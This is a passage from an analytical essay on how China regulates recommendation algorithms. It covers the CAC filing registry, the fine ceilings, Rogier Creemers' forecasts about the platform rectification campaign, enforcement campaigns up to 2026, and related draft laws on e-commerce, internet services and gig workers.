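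| Size | 5,822 algorithms in November 2025 | 796 services in February 2026 |

The CAC counted 446 new service filings in 2025, for a total of 748 by the end of the year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications that run on an already filed model had been registered locally instead. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives totals of 796 services and 481 applications by the end of February 2026. Adding the 72 services and 49 applications in Digital Policy Alert's entry for March and April brings the totals to 868 and 530.

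The 5,822 algorithms probably do not include these service filings. Pi and colleagues' percentages imply about 5,080 generative entries, while Qian, also in November 2025, found more than 6,000 across the two systems.

Scholars disagree about whether the service filing amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local offices, and Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. Its interviews mostly support Sheehan, though the lawyers contradicted one another on details such as who starts the process. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the in-person consultations and testing. One lawyer quoted in Bit Wise said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." This differs greatly from the clear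 process with a legal basis that Creemers saw in the 2021 draft.

### Fines

The draft capped fines at 30,000 yuan, then about $4,600. Creemers told Schoenmakers that this was "pocket change" for a company like Alibaba, which took in about 717 billion yuan in the year to March 2021. He explained in the DigiChina comment that since 1996 ministries had been unable to set higher fines for business offences in their own rules, though the national legislature and the State Council could. The sum was much more serious in 1996, but the limit had stayed the same while the economy grew.

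Creemers suggested to Schoenmakers that the CAC might avoid the limit by fining each infraction separately. If a practice affected ten million customers, a fine of 30,000 yuan for each would total 300 billion yuan, over 40 per cent of Alibaba's turnover for the year. A regulator seems unlikely to collect that much under a departmental rule. China's penalties statute also forbids fining the same unlawful act more than once, and a company could argue that running one pricing algorithm is one act, however many customers it affects.

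Creemers was more accurate in his forecast that the ceiling would rise, which he based on the recent revision of the penalties statute. In November 2021, less than three months after his comment, a State Council notice on carrying out the revised statute raised the general limit on fines in departmental rules to 100,000 yuan. The final Provisions set fines from 10,000 yuan up to that limit. Even the maximum was trivial for a large platform such as Alibaba, which took in 100,000 yuan roughly every five seconds.

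Under Article 31, the regulator first issues a warning or public criticism and orders the company to correct the problem. It imposes the fine only if the company refuses or the circumstances are grave. It must then also suspend updates to the service's information. For a news app, a few days without new stories would cost far more than the fine.

Article 31 also covers only some of the duties, including those on addictive models, user tags, fake accounts, the off switch and filing. For mainstream values, minors, workers, prices and competition, Article 32 refers regulators to the penalties in other laws and rules. This makes Creemers' focus on the 30,000-yuan limit somewhat misleading for price discrimination, at least after the PIPL took effect in November 2021. That law bans such pricing, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in grave cases. Couriers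 are in a weaker position, because Article 20 has no fine of its own and many couriers lack the employment contract that would give them the full protection of labour law.

Creemers did not expect the low fines to last. He told Schoenmakers that Chinese regulators often start with ministerial rules and light penalties, which give companies time to adjust before legislation introduces heavier penalties.

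## Creemers' later account and the fate of his forecasts

In January 2023, when the campaign against platform companies seemed to be ending, Creemers published a working paper on what it had been for. *The Great Rectification* (2023) covers the years 2020 to 2022. He argues that regulators wanted to fix existing problems in the industry and also to reshape it to suit a changing economic policy. He identifies six goals:

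- managing macroeconomic risks;
- maintaining content control;
- addressing emerging social concerns;
- remedying market imbalances;
- mitigating foreign risks;
- supporting technology development.

The Provisions serve at least three of these. The duty to promote mainstream values supports content control, the articles on minors and couriers address social concerns, and those on pricing and competition address market imbalances. If Creemers was right in 2021 that officials worried about consumer debt, the ban on models that lead to excessive consumption also plays a small part in managing macroeconomic risks. The Provisions have little to do with foreign risks or technology development.

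### Rectification or crackdown

Many English-language writers called the campaign a "tech crackdown". Creemers objected to both words in an early 2023 DigiChina forum on whether the campaign was over. He wrote that it had barely touched robotics, business software, semiconductors or biotechnology, so "tech" was inaccurate. Venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, the campaign's most intensive year. He also rejected "crackdown" because Beijing did not want to get rid of the platform companies, whose importance its policy documents kept stressing. He made an exception for online tutoring, which the government had forced to become non-profit. The word also implied that business would eventually return to normal. He preferred "rectification" because, in his view, the state had permanently changed how it governed these companies.

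He developed the argument that April in *The Dreary and the Dramatic*, an essay for The China Story. It disputed the usual account, in which Xi Jinping angrily stopped the stock market listing of Ant Financial and went after the rest of the industry because Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had belittled China's financial regulators in an October 2020 speech. Creemers wrote that officials had started drafting the PIPL in 2018, and that a 2019 State Council document had already listed abuses in the platform economy, set out what regulators should do about them, and assigned the tasks to ministries. In the forum he also asked why Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi had suffered if Ma was the target.

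The dates are good evidence that the campaign was not a sudden whim, but much weaker evidence of why it was so severe. Creemers conceded that companies might not have foreseen its intensity. The algorithm rules fit his timeline fairly well, since officials were already fighting ByteDance over recommendation in 2017. But the Party did not add algorithms to its list of things to regulate until December 2020, two months after Ma's speech, so the campaign may have sped up the rules.

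I find the venture capital figure less persuasive.

It shows that investors still liked Chinese technology as a whole, which is compatible with a crackdown on one part of it. In the same forum, an analyst at the Rhodium Group reported that growth in new hiring at the largest ride-hailing, shopping, gaming and social media companies was down 50 per cent year on year in December 2021. Creemers argued in the essay that Beijing could tolerate the fall in share prices because nearly all the listed fintech companies traded outside mainland China, so many of the investors who lost money were foreign.

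The Rhodium analyst called the campaign a "crackdown" throughout but still wrote that companies would not return to business as usual. A fellow at the Peterson Institute pointed out that Ant had to give up half of its lending business to state companies, which is hard to reverse. Creemers' forecast that the new rules would last was therefore common among specialists, whatever they called the campaign.

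Creemers still holds that Beijing wants useful companies rather than weak ones. Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers in Times Higher Education* (2025) reproduces his comment on how universities and companies work together on AI, in which he said the government expects Chinese companies to support its development goals. He does not appear to have discussed the Provisions again in 2025 or 2026.

### Where content control went

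Content control gradually drops out of Creemers' account. In the working paper it is one of six goals. In the forum he described it as an intervention peculiar to Chinese internet governance, "which regulators would have made anyway". Interviewed in the first half of 2024 for Kalavinka Advisors' *EU/China Relations, AI and the Realities of Technology Competition*, he named financial stability, competition and data use, social concerns such as labour conditions and child protection, industrial policy, and geopolitical risk, but did not mention content.

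The omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since he was answering briefly and referred readers to the working paper. The remark in the forum matters more. If regulators would have imposed content rules anyway, the campaign explains only part of the Provisions. The push for approved material, for instance, predates the campaign. The articles on prices, workers and competition fit the campaign much better. Perhaps the CAC would have regulated recommendation anyway, and the campaign encouraged it to cover more in the same document.

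In the forum, a junior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis separated censorship from technology regulation more sharply. The fellow argued that censorship serves a domestic political need, while technology regulation, including the regulation of "runaway algorithms", addresses a problem that every country faces, and that the two just happened to intensify at the same time. This distinction is useful for separating, say, a campaign against effeminate celebrities from a rule on bank capital, but it works badly for the Provisions, because the CAC put censorship and technology regulation in one text and applied both to the same systems, such as hot-search lists.

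### Other explanations of the campaign

An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China agreed with Creemers that the campaign was not a single event, but had a lower opinion of its results. The analyst described separate overhauls that officials had grouped under a vague slogan, the "disorderly expansion of capital". Some, such as the one in fintech, had produced clear rules, but the analyst considered the algorithm rules unclear. They seemed likely to open up a new field, but how the government would supervise it was "a major uncertainty". In January 2023 the national legislature had invited a professor who argued for lighter regulation, which the analyst took as a sign of official doubt about campaigns in general.

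The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2021) offered a theory of why Chinese regulation swings between very lax and very harsh. Its four players are the top leadership, the regulators, the companies and the public. Power is concentrated in the leadership, which is chronically short of information. Government support for the industry, lobbying by companies and bureaucratic inertia therefore let problems grow until a crisis gets the leadership's attention and it overreacts. Zhang attributes the slow start to a failure of the system, whereas Creemers' Chinese contacts had told him it was deliberate patience.

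Later events fit Zhang's pattern quite well. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy (2025) describes a "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022, followed by a "Catch-Up Era" in which the government loosened restrictions to help the economy. Caixin Global's *The Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform and Balance* (2025) likewise reports strict regulation from 2020, then a more relaxed phase, then renewed scrutiny of prices, employment and algorithms.

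Creemers was mostly talking about rules and Zhang about enforcement, so none of this refutes Creemers. A government can keep all its rules and still enforce them in bursts. Creemers came close to saying so in the 2024 interview, where he expected the tone to change more than the substance. His examples were draft limits on spending in online games, after which the government dismissed the responsible official, and softer rules on sending data abroad. The softer data rules look like a change of substance to anyone who has to comply with them.

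### Did the rules last?

The Provisions remained in force on paper. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an April 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun, places them first among China's AI rules and lists their duties on filing, pricing and letting users turn off recommendations. No revision appears to have followed by December 2026.

Enforcement is a harder test. In November 2024 the four agencies that had issued the Provisions started a campaign against "typical issues" of platform algorithms, as TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) translates the phrase. It ran until 14 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance*. The targets included manipulated trending lists, price discrimination against loyal customers, harm to couriers, and poor services for minors and the elderly, all of which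 the Provisions already covered. According to Lim's *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* (2024), the campaign particularly targeted "information cocoons", which the Provisions do not mention by name.

So the rules were still in use nearly three years after they took effect, but the agencies thought companies were breaking many of them. The campaign also made some of the vague provisions more specific. Article 20 sets no limits on delivery times, but the agencies now said they would act against companies that kept shortening them, as iChongqing's *Chinese Authorities Tackle Algorithmic Exploitation of Delivery Workers* (2024) reported. Platforms had to disclose how they estimated times and planned routes, and to deal promptly with appeals from couriers delayed by accidents or bad weather. The law firm Guantao's *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* describes a checklist for personalised feeds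 that covers users' choice of interests, the management of tags, and whether measures against addiction work.

Companies responded with announcements. Huanqiu's *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明* (2025) reports that Douyin explained its algorithm publicly for the first time in April 2025, and that Weibo started adding short explanatory labels to hot-search terms. Meituan presented eight changes, including measures against courier fatigue, and promised to phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of the year. That promise would change what couriers earn, while the other announcements are mostly about explanation.

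The most precise figures concern propaganda. At a session that the CAC's content bureau organised in March 2025, Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said that the number of media-hosted topics in the top ten of its hot-search list rose 90 per cent in the second half of 2024 compared with the previous period. *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (2025), a report on the event, also quotes him as saying that 96 per cent of that year's hot topics on social and current affairs came from the media. News organisations can add labels such as "refuting rumours" or "official response" to their posts, and Weibo uses these labels to give original content extra weight in recommendations. Wang had good reason to please his hosts, and media outlets also start topics that are simply newsworthy. Still, Weibo gave figures for its progress on this aim, and none as exact are available for how many people use the off switch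 or how often loyal customers pay more.

The CAC responded to content problems with direct pressure on companies. In September 2025 it directed its Beijing office to act against Toutiao for showing unsuitable material on the platform's main trending list, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully investigated and dealt with the case* (2025). The office summoned the company, issued a warning, set a deadline for corrections and demanded strict punishment of the people responsible. The announcement does not mention a fine on the company.

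In January 2026, the CAC introduced a trial "negative list" of practices that algorithms should avoid. It applies to food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping, travel and ticketing, and targets unfair pricing, discriminatory allocation of orders and excessive delivery penalties, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). By May, 14 platforms had carried out 63 improvements and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Meituan announced 13 measures on matters such as overtime and order allocation, and the travel site Qunar set up a task force on price discrimination. These totals do not measure whether couriers now ride more safely or whether two customers see the same price for the same hotel room.

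Fines were fairly rare in the CAC's enforcement of internet rules as a whole. In 2025, its local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). That is about one fine for every eleven summonses. The Trivium analyst's doubts about supervision look reasonable in hindsight. The CAC has continued to apply pressure, but largely through campaigns, meetings and promises, and outsiders have few ways to check the results.

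### Did they move into legislation?

Creemers made his other, more specific forecast in September 2021, when he told Schoenmakers that the algorithm rules would enter legislation "in the not-too-distant future", maybe through a revised consumer protection law, and that the fines could then be huge. The PIPL does not fulfil this forecast, because the legislature had adopted it the month before.

The consumer route has had modest results. In March 2024 the State Council issued implementing regulations for the consumer protection law, which took effect that July. They forbid businesses to charge people different prices for the same thing on the same terms without their knowledge. The ban covers algorithmic price discrimination, though it doesn't mention algorithms, and has no bearing on news feeds or couriers. The fines do not depend on turnover.

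Competition law supports him better. The Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, expressly prohibits companies from using data and algorithms for monopolistic conduct, and fines can reach 10 per cent of the previous year's sales. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, also mentions algorithms. These laws came soon enough and are severe enough to match what he said, but they deal with only a small part of the Provisions, since conduct such as hiding the option to turn off recommendations is not in itself monopolistic.

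The Cybersecurity Law, one of the three laws the Provisions are based on, was an obvious place for the rest. The legislature amended it in October 2025, with effect from January 2026. The new Article 20, quoted in Huanqiu's *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, supports research on algorithms and calls for better AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it contains no specific duties for recommendation systems. Fang Yu, in *迈入"智能时代"新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, notes that the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan, and that platforms face heavier liability if they fail to police content. The larger penalties therefore do more to help the CAC control banned posts than to help shoppers or couriers.

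The planning agency, the market regulator and the CAC issued the Internet Platform Price Behaviour Rules in December 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. These are another set of agency rules, the kind of regulation Creemers expected legislation to replace.

Three drafts from 2026 could change the situation. The one with the largest fines is an amendment to the E-Commerce Law, which the market regulator and the commerce ministry released in July. According to Xinhua's *电子商务法迎修改 明确平台经济各方权利义务* (2026), the current law caps fines at 2 million yuan, though regulators can also order a company to suspend business. The draft would allow fines of up to 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover for especially grave violations. For a company with Alibaba's turnover when Creemers gave his interview, the maximum would be about 36 billion yuan. Regulators could also stop a platform from registering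 new users. The current law already requires a non-personalised option in product searches, but Xinhua's five main areas of change do not include algorithms as such. Hasan Muhammad's *China Moves to Govern the Platform Economy It Built* (2026) does connect the draft with the current five-year plan, which stresses oversight of data, algorithms and platform rules.

The second draft would revise the State Council regulation on internet information services, and comes closest to raising the Provisions themselves to a higher legal rank. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the regulation would grow from 27 articles to 94. According to Yicai's summary, the draft would bar companies from forcing people to use AI-based services and from using algorithms to disrupt public opinion or evade supervision, and would require them to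 do more to protect workers. The summary does not mention price discrimination. The draft would also create a list of seriously untrustworthy companies, which regulators could restrict or ban from the business, according to CCTV News. For a platform, that would be a far more serious penalty than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

The most detailed new rules for couriers would come from the labour ministry, which in October 2026 proposed 54 articles covering delivery riders, ride-hailing drivers and livestreamers. Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026) reports that companies would have to explain their algorithms to workers and have a person review any decision to ban an account or halt orders. According to Tang (2026), in *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers*, the draft also aims to secure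 minimum pay and rest and to curb arbitrary fines on workers. These proposals go well beyond Article 20. But measures issued by a single ministry are normally departmental rules, so the low ceiling on fines that Creemers complained about in 2021 would probably apply to them too.
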